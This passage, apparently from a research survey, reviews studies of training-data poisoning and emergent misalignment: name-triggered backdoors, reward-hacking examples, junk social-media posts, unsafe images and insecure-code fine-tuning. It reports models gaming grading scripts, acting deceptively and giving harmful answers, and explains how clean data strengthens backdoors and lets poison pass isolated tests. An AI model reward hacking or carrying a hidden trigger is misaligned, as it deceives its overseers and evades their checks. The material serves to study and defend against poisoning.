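### Misalignment at a fifth of the dose

A switch to German is harmless, so Clarke and colleagues also tested a harmful trait. They used examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a task's scoring method instead of doing the task well. In one example, the model is asked for a definition and told that the score will depend on the proportion of technical terms. The answer is little more than a list of such terms.

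Each poisoned example included an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, used during training so that the model won't behave that way without it. In this case, the prompt said that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Every training set had 970 examples, so all the runs had the same number of steps.

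The researchers then asked the models questions that had nothing to do with grading, such as how to get money quickly:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% poisoned | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% poisoned | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |

The model that saw 194 poisoned examples gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the one that saw 970. The researchers tested each model at its most misaligned point in training. This raises the rates a little, since models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4%, but far too little to explain the difference. The results come from only 56 questions and one model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other cases.

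Training on some narrowly bad examples causes broadly harmful behaviour, called *emergent misalignment*, even without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues found this with risky financial advice. Homeopathic learning is therefore a danger mainly when the poison seems weak by itself.

### How contrast identifies the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list always appears with the name Michael, so a model trained only on this data could link the tendency towards German to either one. Clean lists remove this ambiguity because they contain the task without the name or the tendency.

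Let the full strength of the trait be 1. The student model attributes a part *x* of it to the task and a part *y* to the trigger. There are *P* poisoned samples, in which the task and the trigger together should produce 1, and *C* clean samples, in which the task alone should produce 0. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty for changing the original model:

*P*(1 − *x* − *y*)² + *Cx*² + *ax*² + *by*²

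The constants *a* and *b* measure how hard it is to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The explanation assumes that *b* is much larger than *a*. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the weights.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to *x* and *y* are zero, which gives

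*P*(1 − *x* − *y*) = (*a* + *C*)*x* = *by*

Without clean data, *C* is zero and *ax* equals *by*. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *b*, the task contributes 30 times as much to the student's trait as the trigger does. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the student shows hardly any of the trait.

Clean samples make *x* more costly, exactly as a larger *a* would. Solving for *y* gives

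*y* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*P* + *b*/(*a* + *C*))

With 5,000 poisoned samples and the same constants, the part of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger is:

| Clean samples | Part attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 77% |

The limit is set by *b*/*P*. If there are too few poisoned samples, no amount of clean data can make the backdoor strong.

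Clean samples that only partly resemble the poisoned ones provide less contrast. To represent this, Clarke and colleagues multiply *C* by a similarity *q* between 0 and 1. When the total size is fixed and large, *y* is greatest at a poisoned share of

√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

The formula puts the peak at a share of 50% for perfectly matching data and lower for anything else. A peak at 30% to 35% would mean a *q* of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is surprisingly low for clean lists in the same format as the poisoned ones. The formula is probably better at predicting that a peak exists than where it is.

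Measurements inside the trained models give some independent support. Clarke and colleagues identified the direction in which an instruction to answer in German shifts Qwen3-8B's internal state, then measured how far training had shifted the state in that direction. Training on poisoned samples alone shifted it slightly for every name, though about twice as far for Michael as for others. Training on the mixture shifted it six times as far for Michael as the poisoned samples alone had, and very little for other names.

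The regression model also wrongly predicts that training on poisoned samples alone will never work, however many there are. Gemma 3 4B began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and did so every time with 200,000. The regression model doesn't include batches either, so it can't explain why too much clean data weakens a small dose of poison. Clarke and colleagues present it as a simplified hypothesis.

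### Why the two findings are compatible

Souly and colleagues found that clean data has little effect, whereas Clarke and colleagues found that it can be decisive. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that Souly's experiments always included some contrast.

In the pretraining runs, each poisoned document usually began with ordinary text and turned to gibberish only after the trigger, so the model could learn from a single document how to continue with and without the trigger. The language-switch documents worked the same way, with English before the trigger and German after it. This may be why Pythia learned the backdoor even from batches in which every sample was poisoned. In the fine-tuning runs, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned sample. The number of these contrasting samples therefore always equaled the number of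 poisoned samples, while the amount of harmless data varied independently.

Once there is enough contrast, adding more should have little effect. In the regression model's table, increasing the number of clean samples from zero to 10,000 raises the trigger's part by 66 percentage points, while increasing it from 10,000 to a million adds 8. A researcher who tested only 10,000 or more clean samples would conclude that clean data hardly matters. Souly's flat curves could be the saturated end of the curve that Clarke and colleagues measured from zero.

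The two studies also measured different responses. Souly and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text or request as in the poisoned samples, whereas Clarke and colleagues mostly tested theirs on something else. One of Clarke and colleagues' image classifiers shows why this matters. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4.

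| Test pictures | Labelled 7, without the added clean pictures | Labelled 7, with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 with the patch | Almost all | Almost all |
| 0 to 4 without the patch | 83.5% | Almost none |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Adding clean data has no visible effect on the results for patched digits of the poisoned kind, which is how Souly's attack success rates behaved. It removes the errors on the same digits without the patch, but creates errors on patched digits of kinds that were never poisoned. This is because the classifier had mostly learned that digits from 0 to 4 are sevens, and with clean data it learned instead that patched digits are sevens.

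*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean samples separately. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up 49% of the training samples. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour often appeared without its trigger.

A researcher could test the reconciliation by repeating Souly's fine-tuning experiment with a fixed number of poisoned samples and from zero to several thousand refusals of harmful requests that lack the trigger. If contrast works as it does in the regression model, then as the number of refusals rises, the success rate on harmful requests with the trigger should change little, compliance without the trigger should fall, and any effect of the trigger on unrelated questions should grow.

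### Testing a suspect data set by itself

A developer who buys training data might test it by fine-tuning a small model on that data alone before mixing it with much more data from other sources. This test can miss harm that appears in the mixture, because it assumes that harm never decreases as the purchased data's share of training rises. Clarke's number lists would pass with 0% German answers, and the reward-hacking examples would pass with 6.7% misaligned answers, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. Both data sets had much stronger effects in a mixture.

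For poison that shows the unwanted behaviour openly, testing the suspect data alone may work better than testing it mixed with clean samples. Without clean samples, the behaviour is less likely to depend on its trigger, so it can appear in ordinary tests. The developer usually won't know which kind of poison to expect, so they should run both tests and try several shares of suspect data in the mixture.

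The clean part of the mixture should come from the data the developer plans to use. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with the original clean answers, 9.7% with general instruction data, and 6.0% with mathematics problems. A developer who mixed the suspect examples only with mathematics problems would have seen no increase over using those examples alone.

The test prompts also need to include whatever sets the suspect data apart, such as an unusual instruction, a recurring name or a fixed template. In Clarke's mixtures, misalignment stayed at its normal level when the prompt asked for a helpful assistant. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, so that none can become a trigger, but they have not tested this.

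It is unclear how common homeopathic learning is outside these experiments. Clarke and colleagues used language models with at most eight billion parameters and did not test pretraining. In their experiments with numbers, the effect disappeared when they replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one. Souly and colleagues studied larger models, but the backdoors they added in pretraining made models produce gibberish or German, and they did not establish how many samples it would take to teach a more complex harmful behaviour.

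## Share of low-quality or unsafe training data

Most bad material enters training data by accident, because developers collect text and images from the web in bulk, although attackers also add poisoned samples on purpose. Two studies varied the share of bad material and described their results as a dose-response relationship. One trained language models on junk posts from Twitter (now X), and the other trained image generators on unsafe pictures. Both teams controlled the dose, but their curves depend heavily on which model counts as the zero dose and on how the trained models were tested.

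### Junk posts in five proportions

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial, popular posts damage language models. In their main definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. The researchers mixed the two kinds in five proportions, kept the total at about 1.2 million tokens, and continued pretraining four models on each mixture. They then repeated instruction tuning on every model with the same 5,000 examples.

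Llama 3 8B gave the following scores. The model in the "No posts" column received only the instruction training.

| Measure | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long-context task | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk on harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

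In the main results, scores fell from 72.1% to 57.2% on school science questions and from 83.7% to 52.3% on a task of finding the most common words in a long text. Reasoning accuracy fell at every step.

The dose-response curves for the safety scores have different shapes. GPT-4o rated each answer to a harmful instruction from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average, so a risk score of 88.8 does not mean that the model complied with 88.8% of the instructions. The risk score hardly changed up to 20% junk, rose 20 points by 50%, and then stayed level. Saturation may explain part of this plateau. The psychopathy score, which comes from a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, fell by 10 points between 20% and 50% junk, then rose by 45.

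Some of these bends may be due to chance, because each score seems to come from a single trained model. In an earlier version of the study, Xing and colleagues reported risks of 77.6, 91.6, 80.2, 88.6 and 88.8 for the same five doses, with the highest at 20% junk. The other models' results also differed from Llama's. For Qwen2.5 7B, the risk was 43.2 with no junk, 61.0 with 80% and 44.4 with 100%, and the psychopathy score never reached 3.

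### Short posts, popular posts and missing control text

Junk posts were both short and popular, so the main experiment cannot show which property did the damage. The researchers therefore also selected posts by one property at a time:

| Posts selected by | Fall in reasoning, control to junk | Rise in risk, control to junk |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 10.0 points | 28.6 points |
| Popularity alone | 16.6 points | 6.4 points |

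This is a good reply for reasoning, since popularity alone did more harm than shortness alone. But the safety results count against it, because most of the increase in risk was associated with shortness. Popularity also involves more than one property, since the short, popular posts were angrier and more negative in tone than the control posts.

Increasing the share of junk also reduces the share of control text. The same curves would appear if junk were harmless and long posts protected the model. In a later version, Xing and colleagues added a random sample of posts, which helps separate these explanations because it contained little junk or control text. Posts with more than 500 reactions supply under 3% of the tokens in the collection, and posts longer than 100 tokens supply about 4%.

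| Training text | Reasoning | Long-context tasks, overall | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% junk, 80% control | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The random posts did more harm than the mixture with 20% junk on all three measures, which would not be expected if only the share of junk mattered. Pure junk was clearly worse than random posts only for reasoning. On long-context tasks and risk, the random posts did nearly as much harm as pure junk, so much of the damage on those two measures probably comes from ordinary short posts or from the lack of long ones.

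The risk score was higher after training on random posts than after training on popular posts alone (71.2) or unpopular posts alone (64.8), which is puzzling because a random sample contains both. The more likely explanation seems to be that the scores of single trained models vary by ten points or more, though moderately popular posts could also be worse than either group.

A researcher could test whether junk itself does harm by holding the control text at, say, 20% of the mixture and replacing different amounts of the ordinary web text in the remaining 80% with junk. Several training runs at each dose would show how much of the curve is due to chance.

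### Which model counts as zero

The "0% junk" model was trained for three passes over 1.2 million tokens of long, unpopular posts. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before this training to 39.7 after it. That increase of 37.5 points is slightly larger than the 36-point difference between 0% and 100% junk. Starting the curve at 2.2 attributes to junk a change that happened without it, but starting at 39.7 leaves out half of the additional training's effect.

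The study contains four possible starting points for the risk score, which reached 88.8 with pure junk:

| Starting point | Risk | Increase with 100% junk |
|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | 61.4 | 27.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts (0% junk) | 68.0 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary web text | 75.2 | 13.6 |
| Random posts | 83.1 | 5.7 |

Höfler's account of causal effects implies that each increase is relevant to a different question. A developer deciding whether to update a model on posts at all should compare junk with no further pretraining. A developer who will train on posts anyway, and wants to know whether viral ones are worse than a typical sample, should compare junk with random posts, which gives an effect about a fifth as large.

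The risk measured at 0% junk also depends on how junk is defined. In a second set of mixtures, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high-quality text by their content. By this definition, Llama's risk was almost the same with 0% junk (83.8) as with 100% (84.4). By the first definition, the same model with the same amount of text had a risk of 68.0 at 0% junk.

### Unsafe images under two kinds of prompt

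Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image generator from scratch on about 8 million captioned images. A classifier had labelled 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe because they showed things such as nudity, violence or weapons. The researchers removed the unsafe images for a dose of 0% and repeated them for doses of 5% and 9.6%. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images:

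| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The same models produce a rising curve with adversarial prompts and a flat one with safe prompts. A developer who tested only safe prompts would conclude that unsafe training images make no difference.

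The overall curve depends on the tester's mix of adversarial and safe prompts. If a share *w* of the prompts is adversarial and the rate of unsafe images from safe prompts stays at 1%, raising the dose from 0% to 9.6% increases the overall rate by *w* × 10.9 percentage points. In the study *w* was 0.9, which gives 9.8 points. If 1% of real users' prompts were adversarial, the increase would be 0.1 points, from about 1.2% to 1.3%. The curve would look flat on a graph, but the model would still produce about 1,100 more unsafe images per million prompts.

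The flat curve is also based on only 5 to 12 unsafe images per model. That is enough to rule out a rise like the one under adversarial prompts, but not to reliably detect a small one. If the true rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a comparison of two models on 1,000 prompts each would miss the difference about three times in four. Friedrich and colleagues regard the 1% as classifier noise, which would make a small real change even harder to detect.

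The steepness of the curve also depends on the subject of the prompts. As contamination rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of all outputs judged unsafe for nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. The share judged unsafe for weapons or drugs rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, although this category made up the largest part of the unsafe training images.

### Repeated images and the lowest doses

Under adversarial prompts, the rate rose by 4.5 points over the first 1.2% of contamination but by only 1.0 point between 5% and 9.6%. A rate of 29% is far from any ceiling on the measurement, so something else must have flattened the curve. Repetition may be one cause, because the two highest doses contain the same 96,000 unsafe images about four and nine times over, and a repeated image probably teaches a model less than a new one. The researchers also added the repeats in equal numbers per category, which changed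 the mix of unsafe subjects as well as the share of unsafe images.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number, the opposite of what Souly's backdoor experiments found for poisoned documents. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the overall rate of unsafe outputs was 20.6% when those images made up 1.2% of the data and 26.2% when they made up 9.6% of a smaller set. But every model was trained for the same number of steps, on about 25.6 million images counting repeats, so the share also determined how many times a model was shown an unsafe image. This was about 310,000 times at a share of 1.2% and about 2.5 million times at 9.6%.

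To separate the effect of the share from that of the number of showings, the researchers trained one model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while a model with a 1.2% share reached 20.0% in the normal time. This suggests that the share matters more than the number of showings, but the difference is small for a comparison of single models.

The researchers trained five models at 0% and five at 1.2%, and generated five sets of images from each. The overall rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% at 0% and from 20.6% to 22.9% at 1.2%. Four values in each set of results appear twice in matching positions, which looks like a copying error, but the remaining values for the two doses still do not overlap. The effect of 1.2% contamination is therefore well supported, but the title's claim that there is no safe dose is not. The only lower dose tested was 0.6%, and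 the 18.4% rate for that model falls within the range for models trained without any unsafe images.

### The floor after filtering

After filtering, 16.6% of outputs across all prompts were still unsafe. A dose of 0% means only that one classifier flagged no training images as unsafe, so some unsafe images could have remained. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that four classifiers all labeled safe, which lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 13.6%. The original images were AI-generated, and training on filtered real photographs instead raised the rate to 23.1%.

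The *text encoder*, the component that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image generator, has a larger effect. The researchers kept it fixed during training, so filtering the images could not change what it had learned earlier from other data. They tried two replacements:

| Text encoder | 0% unsafe images | 1.2% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (original) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
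| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is CLIP further trained to remove unsafe associations. Replacing the original encoder with SafeCLIP lowered the floor by 7 points, but about 2 of those points came from switching to ordinary CLIP. Between 0% and 1.2% unsafe data, the curve rose by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every encoder. Changing the encoder therefore moves the whole curve down without making it much flatter, and even the best encoder leaves a floor of almost 10%.

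In the first version of the study, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the text encoder's own pretraining. They later removed a direction in the encoder's output that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, but the rate of unsafe images did not fall. They now think the generator combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe images. That is plausible, but the encoder could still contribute more than this test suggests, because removing one direction would not remove unsafe associations spread over many.

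The floor also rises without any unsafe data. Fine-tuning the 0% model on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe raised its overall rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The same fine-tuning raised the most contaminated model's rate from 26.4% to 32.2%. Comparing the fine-tuned 0% model with the most contaminated model before fine-tuning would make 9.6% contamination look nearly harmless.

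The floor includes prompts that fail only some of the time. When the 0% model generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, about 16% of the images were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. Testing one image per prompt therefore understates what a persistent user can get, just as testing a single jailbreak attempt does.

Part of the floor may be false alarms. A quarter of the way through training, the classifier flagged 33.5% of the 0% model's images as unsafe, about twice the share at the end. The training data contained no images that it flagged at any stage, so it was probably reacting to half-formed pictures. Friedrich and colleagues also saw badly degraded images trigger it in another experiment. The floor also ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers. Having people check a sample of the flagged images from the 0% and 9.6% models, without knowing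 which model made them, would show how much of the floor is real and whether false alarms are equally common at both doses.

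## Fine-tuning steps, data share and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that has little to do with the data a model was trained on. This makes it more surprising than an image generator producing more unsafe pictures after being trained on them. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* later published their work as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming.

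In Betley and colleagues' most important control, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on computer security. After this training, the model showed no broad misalignment on standard questions. The researchers suggested that a model becomes misaligned when the flawed code implies bad intentions, and that the legitimate request removes this implication. A referee for *Nature* proposed that the control model might simply be responding to strong, harmless cues in its prompts.

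Later results suggest that the control data can also cause misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the control data and asked it the usual questions, framed as preparation for a class. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this framing and almost never without it. If the model had learned only that flawed code can be innocent, mentioning a class should not have brought out misalignment. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers no less often after training on the control data (4.5% to 8.0%) than after training on ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

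In most of these studies, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least about 50. The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues measured a rate of 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

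A low rate of emergent misalignment can also occur without bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on two sets of unusual but harmless examples, compared with the 4.0% an earlier study found after training on deliberately bad code. As with the junk posts, the zero dose should therefore be a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

### Four doses that move together

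A researcher can measure the dose of bad training needed to cause emergent misalignment as the number of training steps, the number of distinct bad examples, or the share of bad examples in the data. The dose could also be the fall in *training loss*, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the answers in its training data. The loss falls as the model learns to reproduce those answers.

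Simple arithmetic connects the first three:

bad examples shown = steps × batch size × share of bad data

With 6,000 examples, a batch size of four and one pass through the data, training takes 1,500 steps. If every example is bad, stopping after 750 steps halves both the steps and the number of different bad examples, and leaves the loss higher. Replacing half of the examples with good ones keeps the 1,500 steps but halves both the share and the number of bad examples. Each dose needs its own experiment:

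| Dose | How to vary it | What stays fixed | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | More passes over the same examples | Unique examples, share | Training loss |
| Unique examples | More examples, fewer passes | Steps, share | Training loss |
| Share | Good examples in place of bad ones | Steps, total examples | Number of bad examples |
| Training loss | A different learning rate or schedule | Steps, examples, share | Size and path of the weight changes |

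Training loss is a result of the treatment, like the number of tokens a model writes under a requested reasoning budget, so researchers cannot assign it directly. It also depends on the model and on how predictable the examples are.

### Steps, passes and unique examples

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code. They trained for one pass through the data, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples, and repeated the training with a second random seed. Each model then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its average score was significantly worse than that of the copy trained on secure code.

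Emergent misalignment appeared with both seeds only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-tuned models affected, and with one seed in three others. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93.3% by step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and recommend stopping early.

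But these models saw each example only once, so the number of different examples they had seen rose with the number of steps, from 1,024 at step 8 to 5,120 at step 40. The late onset could reflect a need for more different examples as easily as a need for more steps. A saved point also counted as safe if its difference from the twin was not statistically significant, so a larger test might have detected misalignment earlier.

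The secure and insecure fine-tuning sets also differ in more than the security of their code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compiled 49 fine-tuning sets from this literature, reports that the two share fewer than 5% of their prompts. Some of the difference in results between models trained on them could therefore come from the prompts.

The curve is much flatter when researchers repeat the same examples. Betley and colleagues found that training for several passes did not increase emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports average rates of 31.9%, 33.0% and 33.5% in Llama-3.1-8B after one, two and three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, although its questions were close to the trained tasks. With another training method, the rate rose from 34.8% to 42.2%.

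Extra passes over the data can still matter when training includes a safeguard against misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on internal features linked to misalignment prevented misalignment during one pass, but the misalignment eventually returned with continued training. To separate the effect of steps from that of unique examples in Schreiber and Goldstein's setting, a researcher could train one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 for five passes over 1,024 examples and another for one pass over 5,120, so that both take 40 steps.

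The size of each step matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. With the same training examples, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. The number of examples or steps is therefore weak evidence about the risk unless the learning rate is also known.

### Misalignment and training loss

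The loss combines the effects of steps, examples and learning rate in one number. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the loss with alignment scores in Qwen and Phi-4 models trained on several kinds of bad data. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment.

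Training time alone could produce this curve, since each step may lower the loss and raise misalignment through separate changes to the weights. To see whether lower loss could occur without more misalignment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score. The largest alignment advantage they found was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that much of it was noise.

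This makes loss a useful predictor for one model and one data set. It doesn't show that a low loss is harmful in itself, because every schedule used the same bad advice. The researchers also trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Losses from different data sets are hard to compare, because a model may reproduce short, formulaic answers easily whether they are good or bad.

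### Mixtures of good and bad examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied the share of bad data in training sets of 6,000 examples. Some sets mixed secure and insecure code, and others mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. The lowest tested shares at which GPT-4o became visibly misaligned were 25% for incorrect health advice and 75% for insecure code, so the true onset in each case may lie anywhere between that share and the next lower one tested.

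Wang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the activations. One of the 2.1 million features responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". This feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%.

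An exploratory test on two small Llama models found a similar gap with bad medical advice. The researcher compared the models' activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. With a 5% share of bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with a 10% share they moved 45% as far. A broad set of questions revealed misalignment only when all of the advice was bad, but prompts optimised to reveal it did so once the share reached 50%.

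### A threshold in the model or a floor in the test

These results could mean that a model changes internally but keeps behaving well until the share of bad data crosses a threshold. They could also mean that its behaviour changes gradually and the test cannot detect the early changes.

A cutoff at a score of 30 can create an apparent threshold. Suppose that alignment scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 (ignoring the limit at 100), and that every extra 25% of bad data lowers the average by 15 points:

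| Share of bad data | Average score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0.003% |
| 25% | 75 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 60 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 45 | 16% |
| 100% | 30 | 50% |

Among 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, a researcher would expect about one to be misaligned at a data share of 25% and 18 at 50%. The misalignment rate seems to rise sharply at 50%, although the average falls by the same amount at every step.

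*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) diluted the weight changes from bad fine-tuning with those from harmless fine-tuning, and found that broad misalignment disappeared before the narrow behaviour the model had learned. The cutoff might also explain this result. If answers to general questions were only just below the cutoff, a small improvement would lift them over it. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, however, so a cutoff can't account for the late onset in their runs.

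Dubiński and colleagues produced the best evidence that a test can miss misalignment at low doses. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, and asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to put the answer in a Python template:

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
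|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the template, misalignment appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The standard questions had missed a large effect at every share up to 90%.

The standard result is still partly right, because the models did answer ordinary questions well. This is probably because the good examples were conversations and the bad ones were code, so the format indicated which behaviour to produce. Clean data can strengthen a backdoor in much the same way. In Wang's mixtures, good and bad code had the same format, which may be why misalignment reached ordinary questions at a share of 75%. There may therefore be a threshold for ordinary conversations but none, or a much lower one, for requests that resemble the bad data.

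The average over eight questions also hides differences between their curves. On the question that offered GPT-4o a single wish, Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

Activation measures have the opposite weakness, because they may react to harmless changes. A distance between two sets of activations cannot be negative, and two models trained on different good advice would also differ somewhat. Such harmless differences may account for part of the 28% shift in the Llama models. The researcher could test this by replacing 5% of the good advice with other good advice and measuring the distance again.

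Nadaf ran a comparable check with a different sensitive measure, the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers. It rose by 128 units after training on bad data from four domains, and by 115 after training on good data with the same number of tokens and spread of domains. Judged misalignment was 26.9% after the bad data and 1.0% after the good, so most of the rise in log-probability was unrelated to misaligned behaviour.

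The toxic persona feature is a more specific measure than a general distance. It perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in Wang's main comparison. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests, so the feature's activity reflected a problem that didn't show up in the main test. The rise at 5% bad data is therefore a good reason to test a model further, but it doesn't prove that the model will misbehave.

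### Response length and resistance to retraining

Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed it from GPT-4o with at most 200 correct examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a recovered model can become misaligned again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested it repeatedly throughout.

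Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase and dropped within 40 safe examples in the second. It stayed low in the third, as though the safe advice had made the model resistant. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues replaced them with safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, the model became misaligned again in the third phase.

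Answer length changed along with other things, and the correction shows that the apparent immunity depended on length. The correction does not show why longer answers protected the model. The model may have learned a new style for safe answers, or the longer answers may have protected it because they contained more training tokens.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Nadaf replies that the difference in length came from Rao and colleagues' own safe answers and was absent from the earlier studies' data sets. Matching the lengths removed the resistance to retraining but left the original misalignment in place. The length artefact is therefore a serious objection to claims about lasting recovery, but a weak one to the claim that narrow training causes broad misalignment.

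The study also failed to reproduce a sharp internal transition. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the weight changes at about the time misalignment began. To look for one, Rao and colleagues compared the small set of trained weights at step *t* with the same weights five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn(*t*) = cos(**w**ₜ₋₅ − **w**ₜ, **w**ₜ₊₅ − **w**ₜ)

The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment and did not return in the later phases. The evidence is not conclusive, because the spike came from a model with very few trained weights, while the misalignment scores cited for comparison came from a model with more. Still, a spike that does not recur when the same training starts again is weak evidence for a general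 threshold.

### The same content in another format

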